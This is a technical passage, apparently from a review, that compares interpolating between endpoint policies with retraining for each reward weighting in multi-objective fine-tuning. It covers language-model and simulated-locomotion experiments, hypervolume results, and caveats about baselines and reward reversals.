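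Users with a minimum requirement need constrained training, which maximises one reward while keeping another above a floor. Li and colleagues tested one such method, Safe RLHF, on a seven-billion-parameter model. Helpfulness rose from 2.33 to 5.02, but harmlessness rose only from 1.78 to 1.83. They suspect that the starting model already came close to meeting the floor, so the weight on harmlessness fell quickly. A low score on the second reward is not a failure if the user only asked for that reward to stay above the floor.

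The *multiple-gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA), a gradient-balancing method, recomputes the reward weights at each step. It finds the weighted average of the reward gradients with the smallest length and moves in that direction, which improves all the rewards. It stops when that length is zero, so it can stay at a policy in a smooth dip, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero. A run with those weights fixed would drift away, because neighbouring policies on the front have a higher weighted sum of rewards. But MGDA takes no user preference and, as *SURF* notes, typically returns one policy per run, so it cannot serve as a baseline for a whole front.

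Li and colleagues propose GAPO, which rescales each gradient by its length before balancing them. A version called P-GAPO scales the gradients to equal length and sums them using the user's weights, which produces a policy for each preference. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) points out that GAPO needs a separate backward pass for each reward. Li and colleagues save memory by using only the gradients of the last layer.

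P-GAPO mostly did better than ordinary retraining at helpfulness weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. This doesn't show that P-GAPO reached a part of the front that bends inward. Each of its steps is also a step on a weighted sum, with weights proportional to μᵢ divided by the length of gradient i, so the two methods' policies at 0.4 may have been trained for quite different balances between the rewards.

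P-GAPO's result can also depend on when training stops. On a smooth front with two rewards, the exact gradients point in opposite directions. If both have length 1 and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the net push is 0.6 toward the first reward, so the policy keeps moving toward that reward's endpoint. It can settle between the endpoints only if the weights are equal. Noisy gradients blur this effect, but a benchmark that uses P-GAPO should report results at several training lengths. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, both baselines' fronts dominate that of rewarded soup, so the choice of baseline doesn't change the conclusion about interpolation.

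## Results of head-to-head comparisons

Three groups of researchers interpolated between endpoint policies, trained separate policies for the reward weightings in between, and scored both on the same tests. The interpolated policies usually scored close to the retrained ones. But several of these near ties are weak evidence, because the rewards hardly conflicted, the endpoint policies scored almost the same, or the retrained policies scored well below what their models could reach.

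### Summaries, captions and walking

In 2023, Rame and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B, a language model already fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction dataset. They trained low-rank adapters with PPO, making two passes over the training data for news summaries and one for each of the other language tasks. For summaries, one reward model, built on GPT-2, scored completeness, and the other, built on BART, scored faithfulness to the article.

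Only three of their comparisons have both a full set of retrained policies and a measured area above the front. A smaller area is better.

| Task | Rewards | Retrained at | Interpolated | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Completeness, factuality | Many weightings | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | Completeness, factuality | Many weightings | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | BLEU1, ROUGE | Many weightings | 0.140 | 0.140 |
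| Stack Exchange answers | Two answer-quality models | Midpoint only | Front passes through the retrained point | – |
| Movie reviews | Two answer-quality models | Midpoint only | Front passes through the retrained point | – |
| Assistant | Two answer-quality models | Midpoint only | Front passes through the retrained point | – |
| Simulated walking | Speed, speed minus effort | Midpoint only | Front slightly below the retrained point | – |

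The two summary tasks used the same reward models, so differences in area are comparable between them. Retraining beat interpolation by 0.027 on news and trailed it by 0.010 on Reddit. Retraining can fall behind only through noise, incomplete training or the KL penalty. The same causes could account for part of its lead on news, but it is impossible to tell how much without repeated runs. Area is also measured in units of one reward multiplied by the other, so it does not show how much reward a particular user would lose.

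The three tasks in the middle of the table used reward models that were likely to agree. All came from the OpenAssistant project and assessed whether a response adequately answered the prompt, though they differed in architecture and training procedure. When two rewards measure nearly the same quality, a policy trained on either one should do well on both, and interpolating between the two policies should lose little performance.

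For captioning, Rame and colleagues continued training an existing model for six epochs with a variant of REINFORCE. With BLEU1 and ROUGE as rewards, the areas under the interpolated and retrained fronts were equal to three decimal places. The interpolated front was clearly above the retrained one for BLEU4 and ROUGE, but below it for BLEU1 and METEOR, a metric that gives credit for synonyms. Averaging the endpoint policies' predictions instead of their weights scored higher but took twice the compute to run. So even where interpolation tied with retraining, averaging the weights did not recover all the performance available from the endpoint policies.

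Another captioning test used an equal average of five policies, each trained on a different metric. The averaged policy outscored the starting model on every metric except CIDEr, which the starting model had already been trained on. Averaging can evidently combine more than two rewards, but improving on the starting model is easier than matching a policy retrained on the sum of all five.

The walking task gives the simplest example of what a weighted sum means. A simulated humanoid earned

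velocity − α · Σₜ aₜ²,

where aₜ is the action at time t and α sets the price of effort. One endpoint policy trained with α = 0 and learned to take risks. The other trained with α = 1 and was more cautious. Averaging these two rewards equally gives the same formula with α = 0.5, so the retrained policy simply had an intermediate price of effort. It scored slightly above the interpolated front. In image generation, by contrast, the interpolated front was above the retrained one.

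Together, the 2023 results make a large general loss from interpolation unlikely for rewards of this kind, but they cannot rule out a small one.

### Looser and stricter tests for code

Later evidence comes from much larger models. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, trained models to solve competitive-programming problems, where a program must give the right answer within a time and memory limit. Their reward depends on a threshold k:

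Rₖ(y) = 1 if program y passes every test with input length below 10ᵏ, and 0 otherwise.

With k = 2, a slow program can earn the reward because even an inefficient algorithm finishes quickly on a short input. With no threshold (k = ∞), the program must pass every test, including large inputs that require an efficient algorithm. Zheng and colleagues trained separate policies for k = 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and ∞, all from the same starting weights.

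Their main model was CWM, a 32-billion-parameter code model from Meta, and they started from a checkpoint saved before its reinforcement learning. They trained it in three settings: reasoning alone, reasoning with Python as a tool, and working in a terminal with access to files. They repeated the reasoning setting with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, first fine-tuned on public reasoning data. The test problems came from LiveCodeBench, and they evaluated every policy on the full set of tests, regardless of its training threshold.

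Each submission received one of four labels: correct, over a time or memory limit, wrong answer or crash, or unreadable. On hard problems, policies trained with loose tests exceeded the limits more often, while policies trained with strict tests gave more wrong answers. The share of problems solved hardly changed. This trade-off appeared only near the limit of what a model could do. The 32-billion-parameter model showed it only on hard problems, while the smaller model already showed it on medium ones.

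The trade-off could have been an artifact of the labels, since a program that runs out of time may also contain a bug. Zheng and colleagues therefore reran these programs with a hundred times the time limit and asked a language model to judge those that still did not finish. Depending on the policy, 5% to 32% of the programs labelled too slow were also wrong. The trade-off remained after this correction and across random seeds.

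Averaging the weights of a loosely trained policy and a strictly trained one produced policies whose failures shifted smoothly from exceeded limits to wrong answers as the strict policy's share grew. The shift followed the same path as the separately trained policies in all three settings and for both model sizes. The evidence is a set of plots, with no hypervolume or reward gap to measure how close the match was.

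The match is easier to achieve than it may appear. If every policy solves 40% of the problems and unreadable answers are rare, the two remaining kinds of failure add up to about 60%, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line. Any policy with a 40% solve rate falls on that line, including a random choice between the two endpoint policies. The comparison shows that averaging the weights preserved the solve rate and gave gradual control over the kind of failure. It could not show whether retraining can find policies well above the line, since the separately trained policies did not rise above it.

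Nested rewards also conflict less than most pairs. Any program that passes all the tests also passes the short ones, so it earns both rewards. With weight μ on the loose reward and 1 − μ on the strict one, the weighted sum gives a program 1 if it passes everything, μ if it passes only the short tests, and 0 otherwise. The weighting therefore changes only how much partial credit a slow program gets. Much of what one endpoint policy learns should help the other, so their parameters should diverge less than those of a policy trained to help and a policy trained to refuse.

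Zheng and colleagues note that the policy trained on the strictest reward did not match or beat the others on every measure, so there was a real trade-off to reproduce. They trained the intermediate policies with intermediate thresholds rather than on weighted sums of the two endpoint rewards. The study therefore tests whether interpolation can replace a family of separately trained policies, which is a slightly different question from whether it attains the highest weighted reward.

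The weight differences between the policies were high-rank and spread almost evenly across most layers, so smooth interpolation is not limited to low-rank adapters. When the coefficients went past the endpoints, as far as −0.5 and 1.5, the solve rate stayed nearly flat and the failures kept shifting in the same direction. Beyond that range, many answers ran out of tokens and became unreadable.

Although the solve rate was flat, the policies solved different problems, so two policies at the same position in the plot can be quite different models. Across all coefficients, including those beyond the endpoints, 47.2% of the hard problems were solvable at some settings but not at others, 24.4% were solvable at every setting, and 28.5% at none.

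### Ten comparisons on newer models

Karouzos and Aletras report the broadest set of hypervolumes, comparing eleven interpolated policies with five retrained ones on four models and three tasks. They mainly studied LambdaMix, which trains two adapters together.

- **Helpfulness and harmlessness.** Models answered prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset in which many requests are risky. Two learned models scored the answers to 1,354 test prompts.
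- **Maths with instructions.** Models solved school maths problems from GSM8K while obeying two extra constraints, such as using at most 40 words or no commas. A program checked the answer and the constraints on 300 test problems. A strict word limit leaves little room for working, which is one way the two rewards conflict.
- **Rewriting comments.** Models rewrote comments from the SynthPAI dataset so that readers could not infer facts such as the writer's age. One reward measured how much of the wording survived. For the other, a language model judged whether the rewrite still supported the inference. There were 111 test comments.

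The comparisons covered ten model-task pairs, with all four models on the first two tasks and only the two largest on the third. Each policy used a rank-8 adapter, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a KL coefficient of 0.2. According to the paper, the interpolated policies merge the GDPO policies trained at the two corner weightings, so the five GDPO policies are the retrained set to compare them with.

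| Task | Model | Interpolated (11) | Retrained (5) | Difference | Limit with shared endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Olmo 3 7B | 0.6239 | 0.4628 | +0.1611 | 0.035 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.7373 | 0.7385 | −0.0012 | under 0.001 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7426 | 0.7409 | +0.0017 | 0.001 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.7479 | 0.7518 | −0.0039 | 0.001 |
| Maths with instructions | Olmo 3 7B | 0.4136 | 0.4497 | −0.0361 | 0.061 |
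| | Qwen3-4B | 0.5929 | 0.5932 | −0.0003 | 0.006 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.6853 | 0.6748 | +0.0105 | 0.050 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.7964 | 0.8299 | −0.0335 | 0.189 |
| Rewriting comments | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.4193 | 0.4146 | +0.0047 | 0.006 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.3598 | 0.4224 | −0.0626 | 0.007 |

A higher hypervolume is better. The two methods' hypervolumes differ by no more than about 0.011 in six of the ten pairs. Interpolation trails by more than that in three pairs and leads by a wide margin in one.

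The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the largest possible difference between the hypervolumes if both sets contain the same two endpoint policies. In the running example, the endpoint policies at (0.3, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.3) alone dominate an area of 0.45. If no other policy scores above 0.9 on either reward, no set containing them can dominate more than 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The hypervolumes of two such sets therefore differ by at most 0.36, the product of the endpoint policies' differences on the two rewards (0.6 × 0.6). The table uses the wider of the two reported ranges for each reward, so the limits are on the high side.

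### Two pairs with mismatched endpoints

Interpolation's large lead on helpfulness and harmlessness with Olmo 3 7B is more than four times its limit. This fits the mismatch noted earlier in the helpfulness ranges, which are 2.95 points for the interpolated set and 0.53 for the retrained set. The harmlessness ranges also differ, at 3.84 and 1.08 points respectively.

Karouzos and Aletras also merged the same endpoint adapters in four other ways, and the range in helpfulness was between 2.1 and 3.1 points. They trained a router to choose among the endpoint adapters and a merged version of them, and its range was 6.1. The five policies retrained with GRPO had a range of only 0.86, similar to that of the GDPO policies. The ranges are therefore wide for the methods that use the endpoint adapters and narrow for the retrained policies, most likely because the merging methods used different adapters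 from those in the retrained set or because the two groups ran under different conditions. The paper does not comment on the discrepancy. It does not affect all the Olmo 3 7B results, since the two sets' accuracy ranges on maths are close, at 0.283 and 0.290.

The largest deficit for interpolation, 0.0626 on comment rewriting with Qwen3.6-27B, is about nine times the limit, but it has the same problem. Among the retrained policies, the privacy score never fell as its weight rose, and it ranged over 0.1081, or 12 of the 111 comments. The interpolated set should include both ends of that range, but it covers only 0.0541, or six comments. Averaging weights can't explain the narrower range, because the policies at the ends aren't averaged.

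Neither pair can count as evidence about interpolation. Excluding them removes interpolation's best and worst results. In six of the remaining eight pairs, the interpolated and retrained policies nearly tied, and in the other two the interpolated policy did worse.

Smaller mismatches remain between the two sets' ranges. On maths with Olmo 3 7B, both sets were fully ordered on both rewards, so their ranges should be identical, but they differ by two problems out of 300 for accuracy and by seven constraint checks out of 600. Greedy decoding involves no chance, but rounding when the adapters are merged could cause differences of this size. On comment rewriting with Qwen3.5-9B, the ranges for preserved wording differ more, at 0.053 and 0.038. On maths with Qwen3.6-27B, the ranges agree exactly.

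### Which ties are informative

For helpfulness and harmlessness on the three Qwen models, the limits are 0.001 or less. The endpoint policies' scores differed by only about half a point, while the hypervolume is measured over an 18-point scale. Two sets that shared these endpoints would therefore have nearly equal hypervolumes, even if one method were much better in the middle of the front. The actual differences slightly exceed the limits, so either a few intermediate policies must have outscored the endpoint policies or the endpoint scores must differ slightly between the sets. In either case, these three ties provide very little evidence about what averaging loses.

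The limits are also low, at about 0.006, for maths with Qwen3-4B and for comment rewriting with Qwen3.5-9B. A substantial difference was possible only in the three other maths results, and not all of those are ties.

| Model | Accuracy range, retrained | Hypervolume difference | Average weighted score, interpolated | Average weighted score, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.247 | +0.0105 | 0.7835 | 0.7854 |
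| Olmo 3 7B | 0.290 | −0.0361 | 0.5987 | 0.6155 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.750 | −0.0335 | 0.8518 | 0.8907 |

Interpolation has a higher hypervolume than retraining on one model and a lower one on two. The comparison favours interpolation because it uses eleven interpolated policies and only five retrained ones. If each set's scores were evenly spaced along a straight front, the extra policies would add about 0.004 to interpolation's hypervolume on the first two models and 0.014 on the third. Subtracting this advantage shrinks interpolation's lead on Qwen3.5-9B to about 0.007 and widens its deficit on Qwen3.6-27B to almost 0.05.

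The average weighted scores have the opposite bias because, as explained earlier, the coarser grid raises the retrained average. If scores change linearly with the weighting, this bias accounts for about 0.012 of the 0.017 gap on Olmo 3 7B and 0.025 of the 0.039 gap on Qwen3.6-27B. Retraining stays ahead on both models, but the remaining gap on Olmo is less than half a point out of 100, which is hard to reconcile with the large difference in hypervolume. The evidence for a real loss from interpolation is stronger on Qwen3.6-27B, where both measures favour retraining after the adjustments.

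That model also had by far the most different endpoint policies. Accuracy varied by 75 percentage points across the retrained set, compared with 29 on Olmo 3 7B and about 11 on Qwen3-4B. Averaging would plausibly lose more when the endpoint policies behave so differently, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The 300-problem test also leaves considerable noise, with a standard error of about 2.6 points at 70% accuracy, and each policy comes from a single training run.

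Other ways of combining the same endpoint policies recovered part of the loss. On Qwen3.6-27B, Karouzos and Aletras tried DARE, which discards 90% of each endpoint policy's weight changes and scales up the rest. DARE reached a hypervolume of 0.8142 and task arithmetic reached 0.8225, compared with 0.7964 for plain interpolation and 0.8299 for retraining. On Olmo 3 7B, task arithmetic reached 0.4512, slightly above the retrained policies' 0.4497, while DARE scored no better than interpolation.

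An equal average keeps only half of each endpoint policy's change from the starting model. Task arithmetic can keep both changes in full, so its success suggests that policies near the middle of the interpolation sometimes stay too close to the starting model. But some of the gain must come from trying more settings, because Karouzos and Aletras evaluated 25 task arithmetic combinations and only five retrained policies.

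### How strong the retrained policies were

A near tie with retraining means less in these experiments because the retrained policies were not close to the best their model could do. With Qwen3.5-9B at equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.586 on helpfulness and 8.487 on harmlessness, while the GDPO policy scored 5.040 and 7.747. The improvement on each reward is larger than that reward's range across the five retrained policies. LambdaMix used no more training responses for its whole set of policies than a single GDPO run did.

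The interpolated policy had two rank-8 adapters, whereas each retrained policy had one. A control with the adapter mixture and reward weighting fixed at (½, ½) helps separate the effect of this extra capacity from other causes. Because two rank-8 adapters in a fixed mixture amount to one rank-16 adapter, the control was in effect a policy retrained for equal weights at double the rank. Its hypervolume was 0.820, compared with 0.741 for all five GDPO policies together.

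So most of the difference between LambdaMix and the retrained set on this task can be obtained without varying the weighting. The higher rank may have helped, as may the adapters' starting values, if they differed from those in the GDPO runs. A policy trained for one fixed weighting could score far above the retrained baseline with the same number of updates. The interpolated set scored 0.743, which was just as far below the baseline.

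The results also depended on the retraining algorithm. Across the ten pairs, using GRPO instead of GDPO changed the hypervolume by a median of 0.012, raising it in some pairs and lowering it in others. This change is at least as large as the gap between interpolation and retraining in any of the six near ties. On maths with Qwen3.5-9B, the choice of algorithm determines whether interpolation or retraining scores higher.

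LambdaMix's hypervolume on maths was also 0.06 to 0.14 higher than that of the GDPO policies for all four models. Better training could therefore raise the retrained front, the interpolated front or both. Endpoint policies trained at rank 16 might also move farther from the starting weights and become harder to average. Repeating the comparison on Qwen3.5-9B with rank-16 adapters in every run would show whether interpolation still performs as well as retraining.

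## Cases in which interpolation falls short

Several papers report that rewarded soup underperforms, but they compare it with different baselines. Only a comparison with policies retrained for each reward weighting μ measures how much performance is lost by averaging model weights. A better merging method may win because the models it merges are better, and a single model that takes μ as an input may win because of its training objective. The most severe failure appears in a study that doesn't compare rewarded soup with any other method.

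### Against retrained policies

As described earlier, Li and colleagues found that retrained fronts dominated the interpolated one, and Karouzos and Aletras found that interpolation trailed on maths with Qwen3.6-27B. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide two more comparisons in *One Model for All*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpful and harmless behaviour. The retrained policies cover five weightings (0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 on one reward), and the interpolated policies cover eleven.

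| Rewards | Interpolated (11) | Retrained (5) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour and helpfulness | 6.100 | 6.769 | −0.669 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 8.905 | 9.047 | −0.142 |

Interpolation has the lower hypervolume in both rows of the table despite its six extra policies. If scores change linearly with the weighting, the average distances the paper reports between policies in each set imply fronts about 2.2 to 2.5 units long. On a straight front of that length, the extra policies would raise interpolation's hypervolume by up to about 0.2, so the loss from averaging is probably larger than the table shows.

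He and colleagues had little reason to favour either method, since both are baselines for their own. But their paper gives PPO settings only for their own method and reports no repeated runs of the two baselines. They also standardise rewards with running averages. If each method's scores were standardised with separate averages, the hypervolumes would not be comparable.

*Bone Soups* includes retrained policies in one of its three tasks, long-form question answering with T5-large, a fairly small language model. One reward model checks each sentence for factual errors, another checks shorter segments for irrelevance, and a third checks the whole answer for completeness. The number of policies on each front is in brackets.

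| Rewards | Retrained | Interpolated |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality and relevance | 0.27 (2) | 0.28 (11) |
| Completeness and relevance | 0.61 (3) | 0.82 (11) |
| Factuality and completeness | 0.16 (2) | 0.17 (10) |

Here interpolation has the higher hypervolume, but the comparison uses only two or three retrained points, not a full retrained front. The average weighted rewards don't show which method is better either. For factuality and relevance, the paper reports 0.15 for retraining and 0.77 for interpolation, which is hard to reconcile with nearly equal hypervolumes. Dividing the sum over two retrained policies by eleven instead of two would produce a difference of about this size.

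With all three rewards at once, however, *Bone Soups* reports that the retrained front dominates the front of rewarded soup, which used 66 weightings. Dominance doesn't depend on a reference point, and having more policies should have helped interpolation, so this is a real shortfall. The paper shows it only in a plot, so its size in weighted reward is unknown.

### Ingredients trained on mixed rewards

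*Bone Soups* keeps the averaging step, which takes little compute, but changes how the ingredients are trained. Each ingredient trains on a weighted sum in which one reward has the main weight and the others share the rest equally. The main weight is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, whichever gives the highest hypervolume after a fifth of the training steps. As described earlier, the method then solves a linear equation for λ so that the ingredients' reward weightings combine to give μ.

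The paper motivates this with a model that has only two parameters, x and y, and the rewards

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The endpoint policies are at (1, 1) and (3, −1). The ingredient policies trained on mixed reward weightings of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) are at about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). The table below gives the results for a user with equal weights. Its third row and two reward columns are not in the paper.

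| Policy | (x, y) | Weighted reward | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | (2, −0.6) | −2.60 | 0 |
| Endpoints, λ = μ | (2, 0) | −3.50 | 0.90 |
| Endpoints, best λ | (2.43, −0.43) | −2.86 | 0.26 |
| Mixed ingredients, equal average | (2, −0.58) | −2.60 | under 0.001 |

More than two thirds of rewarded soup's loss comes from setting the interpolation coefficients λ equal to the reward weights μ, and choosing λ = (0.29, 0.71) instead recovers that part. The remaining 0.26 comes from using endpoints that were each trained on a single reward, because the optimum doesn't lie on the line between them.

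Mixed ingredients are worse, however, for a user who cares only about r₁. The linear equation gives this user λ = (3, −2), which produces a policy at about (1, 0.06) and loses 0.87 of reward. Rewarded soup returns the endpoint policy and loses nothing. With these two mixed ingredients, the method interpolates only for weightings between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Outside that range it extrapolates, which works only if rewards keep changing predictably beyond the ingredients.

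On the three pairs of rewards in the question-answering task, the method raised hypervolume from 0.28 to 0.35, 0.82 to 0.86 and 0.17 to 0.20. It also beat rewarded soup with each of three random seeds. The other two tasks used Llama 2 7B and had no policies retrained for the intermediate weightings.

| Rewards | Rewarded soup | Averaged predictions | Mixed ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
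| Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Faithfulness and general quality of summaries | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |

The middle column shows results for the method of Shi and colleagues, which averages the endpoint policies' predictions and so doesn't need their weights to be compatible. It does almost exactly as well as rewarded soup. If a barrier between the endpoint policies were limiting rewarded soup, averaging predictions should have done much better, so the limit is more likely the endpoint policies themselves.

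Training curves from the question-answering task also show that an endpoint policy isn't necessarily the best available policy for its own reward. Training stopped when a policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed a threshold, and the factuality-only run reached that threshold sooner than the runs on mixed rewards. The mixed runs ended with higher factuality, even though factuality had less weight in their rewards. *Bone Soups* suggests that combining several reward models offsets their individual errors and makes training more stable. Averaging doesn't cause this loss, because a retrained set would contain the same weak policies at the weightings that use only one reward.

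The size of the gain is uncertain because the new method also includes an extra step. After merging, it moves the weights up to 50% farther from the starting model, by a distance chosen on validation data. This step alone improved the Pareto front for helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper describes no such step for rewarded soup, although it would require no additional training. Applying it to both methods would show how much the mixed rewards contribute.

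Another test in the paper kept the mixed ingredients but set λ = μ, to separate the effect of the ingredients from the effect of the choice of λ. The resulting policies did worse than rewarded soup on the factuality and completeness pair, and only slightly better on the other two pairs. This makes sense, since an ordinary average of ingredients that are already mixtures can't reach the ends of the front. Mixed ingredients therefore need the linear equation, and the extrapolation that comes with it, to serve users with strong preferences.

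### Against a single model conditioned on μ

MOC, a method from He and colleagues, writes the reward weighting into the prompt and trains one model on all eleven weightings. Its hypervolume is 14.176 for humour and helpfulness and 10.220 for harmlessness and helpfulness, well above those of both retraining and interpolation.

On humour and helpfulness, MOC has more than twice the hypervolume of the retrained policies. Each retrained policy was trained for a whole run on one weighting, so a single model that learns all eleven should struggle to match them. MOC's extra policies account for some of the lead, but a difference this large suggests that the retrained policies were far from their optimum. The comparison therefore shows that better training can improve the whole front, but not that averaging weights was the problem.

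MOC also optimises something other than a weighted sum. It adds a penalty when the average rewards, after standardising, are too far from the weighting. With μ = (0.6, 0.4), training pulls the two standardised rewards toward 0.6 and 0.4. In the paper's toy task, an agent has 200 steps to gather wood or catch fish and succeeds half the time at either, so the possible average outcomes lie on the line wood + fish = 100. A user with weights of 0.6 on wood and 0.4 on fish gets a weighted reward of 60 from gathering only wood, but 52 from a 60–40 split. MOC is trained toward the split. The paper criticises ordinary training on the weighted sum for letting one reward dominate, but gathering only wood is the right answer if the user's preference is linear.

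*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older method of this kind, Conditional Language Policy (2024), which feeds the reward weights into the model's attention layers. He et al. note that this older method trains on a linear weighted sum, as ordinary retraining does. Its objective is therefore closer to what a linear user wants.

Researchers who propose a new method have more reason to tune it carefully than to tune its rivals. Results for Rewards-in-Context (RiC), which fine-tunes one model on responses labelled with their reward scores, show how much a baseline's performance can vary. *Bone Soups* and a paper by He and colleagues both compared RiC with rewarded soup, using Llama 2 7B, HH-RLHF prompts and what appear to be the same reward models.

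| Rewards | Source | Rewarded soup | RiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | *Bone Soups* | 1.06 | 0.45 |
| | He and colleagues | 8.905 | 9.257 |
| Helpfulness and humour | *Bone Soups* | 1.12 | 0.66 |
| | He and colleagues | 6.100 | 6.692 |

The scales differ between rows, so scores can be compared only within a row. Rewarded soup does better in both comparisons in one paper and worse in both in the other. Different reference points or different training settings for the baselines could contribute to this disagreement. A paper's ranking of rewarded soup against the method it proposes deserves at least as much caution as these comparisons.

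Comparing methods with different numbers of policies can also make one look weak. In a further test on HH-RLHF, He and colleagues trained Zhou and colleagues' method only with equal reward weights, to save compute. The resulting policy had a hypervolume of 3.745, compared with 10.22 for MOC's set of policies.

### A collapse between two running policies

*LEMUR* reports a different kind of failure. Its interpolation test uses MO-Cheetah, a simulated running task. Two scripted teachers judge pairs of movement clips, and a separate reward model learns from each teacher's judgments. The simulator has two reward components, presumably speed and a penalty for effort, which teacher A weights (0.6, 0.4) and teacher B weights (0.4, 0.6).

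*LEMUR* trained one policy per teacher from the same initial weights, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses stored experience. It then averaged all the parameters of the two policies at five coefficients and scored each result by the teachers' true preferences. The figures are means and standard deviations over five seeds. The last two columns are not in the paper but are calculated from the two returns.

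| Share of A's policy | Share of B's policy | Return for A | Return for B | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2,332 ± 549 | 1,485 ± 360 | 4,025 | −208 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1,029 ± 42 | 636 ± 28 | 1,815 | −150 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 820 ± 65 | 498 ± 44 | 1,463 | −146 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 896 ± 180 | 546 ± 119 | 1,597 | −154 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2,428 ± 299 | 1,548 ± 195 | 4,189 | −213 |

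Both returns fall steeply toward the middle. *LEMUR* suggests that the two policies no longer shared a linearly connected region of weight space. The table doesn't include the endpoint policies, but we can still test this explanation because the equal average of A and B is also the equal average of the policies in the first and last rows. Linear mode connectivity would require that average to score at least 2,380 for teacher A and 1,517 for teacher B. It scores about a third of that for each, so the line between the two policies crosses a deep barrier.

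Conflict between the teachers can't explain the barrier, because both teachers' returns depend almost entirely on component 1, which is measured in thousands while component 2 is measured in hundreds. Compared with the last row, the midpoint policy scores 67 higher on component 2 but 2,726 lower on component 1. Its return is therefore much lower even for teacher B, which is meant to favor calm and efficient movement.

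It is less clear how much retraining would help here, since the test includes no policy retrained for equal weights. The closest match is a baseline from the main experiments, a single SAC agent trained on the average of the two learned rewards, which also performed poorly. A policy retrained for equal weights might also fail, so the reward gap at (½, ½) could be small even though interpolation failed badly.

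Better policies were certainly possible. *LEMUR* trains six policies together on different weightings and lets them share their stored experience. Its best policies average 4,886 on a measure that puts two thirds of the weight on the worse-off teacher. On the same measure, the interpolated midpoint scores about 605 and the policy in the last row scores 1,841. The comparison favors the joint method because its figure comes from its best attempts rather than an average over attempts, but this can hardly explain an eightfold difference at the midpoint.

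### Which explanations anyone has tested

The usual explanations for poor interpolation are that the endpoint policies are too far apart, training was long, the rewards conflict, or the policies did not start from a pre-trained model. All are plausible, but an experiment supports one of them only if it changes that factor and little else.

*Bone Soups* comes closest to varying the distance between the policies being interpolated, since policies trained on similar mixtures of rewards should end up closer together. Rewarded soup corresponds to a main weight of 1, where each policy is trained on a single reward.

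| Main weight | Factuality and relevance | Completeness and relevance | Factuality and completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rewarded soup) | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

Hypervolume rises steadily only in the first column. Lowering the main weight also changes when training stops and how λ is set, and the second row introduces the extra step away from the starting model. The results show that mixing helps, but not whether distance explains the gain.

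Rame and colleagues tested the effect of training length more directly in 2023 by doubling it, and interpolation still worked. Doubling a short fine-tuning run is a modest change, though, so this result is weak evidence about a policy that learns to run from scratch. *LEMUR* tested interpolation only between fully trained policies, so it is unknown whether the barrier existed early in training or appeared later.

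The evidence that conflict between rewards makes interpolation fall short is mixed. The collapse on MO-Cheetah shows that interpolation can fail even when the rewards almost agree. *LEMUR* tested interpolation only at its mildest level of disagreement between teachers, although its other experiments used weights as far apart as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). He and colleagues found the smaller shortfall for harmlessness and helpfulness, but Lee and colleagues, using other reward models, found a strong conflict between these two qualities. The loss on Qwen3.6-27B suggests that conflict may still matter on language tasks, but none of these studies increased conflict while holding everything else fixed.

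The most natural explanation for the shortfall on MO-Cheetah is that its two policies, unlike the language-model endpoints, didn't share a pre-trained start. They apparently had to learn to run separately, and may have found different ways of doing it. The pre-training stage in *LEMUR* collects varied experience for later use, and the paper doesn't describe it as giving the policies a common skill. But MO-Cheetah also differs from the language tasks in its networks, algorithm and training length, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of pre-training.

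A branching experiment could test whether shared training reduces the loss from interpolation. The experimenter would train one policy on the equal-weight reward, save it at several points, and start a pair of endpoint runs from each saved copy. Every pair would train for the same number of further steps. The barrier for each pair is how far the midpoint's score falls below the average score of its endpoints. Smaller barriers in later branches would indicate that shared training helps. Repeating the experiment with longer branches would show how quickly that benefit fades, and measuring the distance between the endpoint weights in every pair would show whether distance predicts the loss.

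## Rewards that fall as their weight rises

A user who raises the weight on harmlessness expects a more harmless model. A set of policies responds *monotonically* to a reward if the mean score on that reward never falls as its weight rises. A fall from one setting to the next is a *reversal*. Reversals make it hard to predict what a change in the weighting will do, and Karouzos and Aletras count them for every method that offers a range of weightings. Even perfectly retrained policies can show reversals, so a reversal among interpolated policies doesn't prove that averaging model weights caused it.

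### Retraining without a KL penalty

Take two rewards and move some weight from the first to the second, so that the reward weighting changes from (1 − w, w) to (1 − v, v), with v greater than w. Let a and b be the changes in rewards 1 and 2 from the old retrained policy to the new one. If training maximises the weighted sum exactly, the old policy is the best at the old weighting and the new policy is the best at the new one:

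(1 − w)a + wb ≤ 0 and (1 − v)a + vb ≥ 0.

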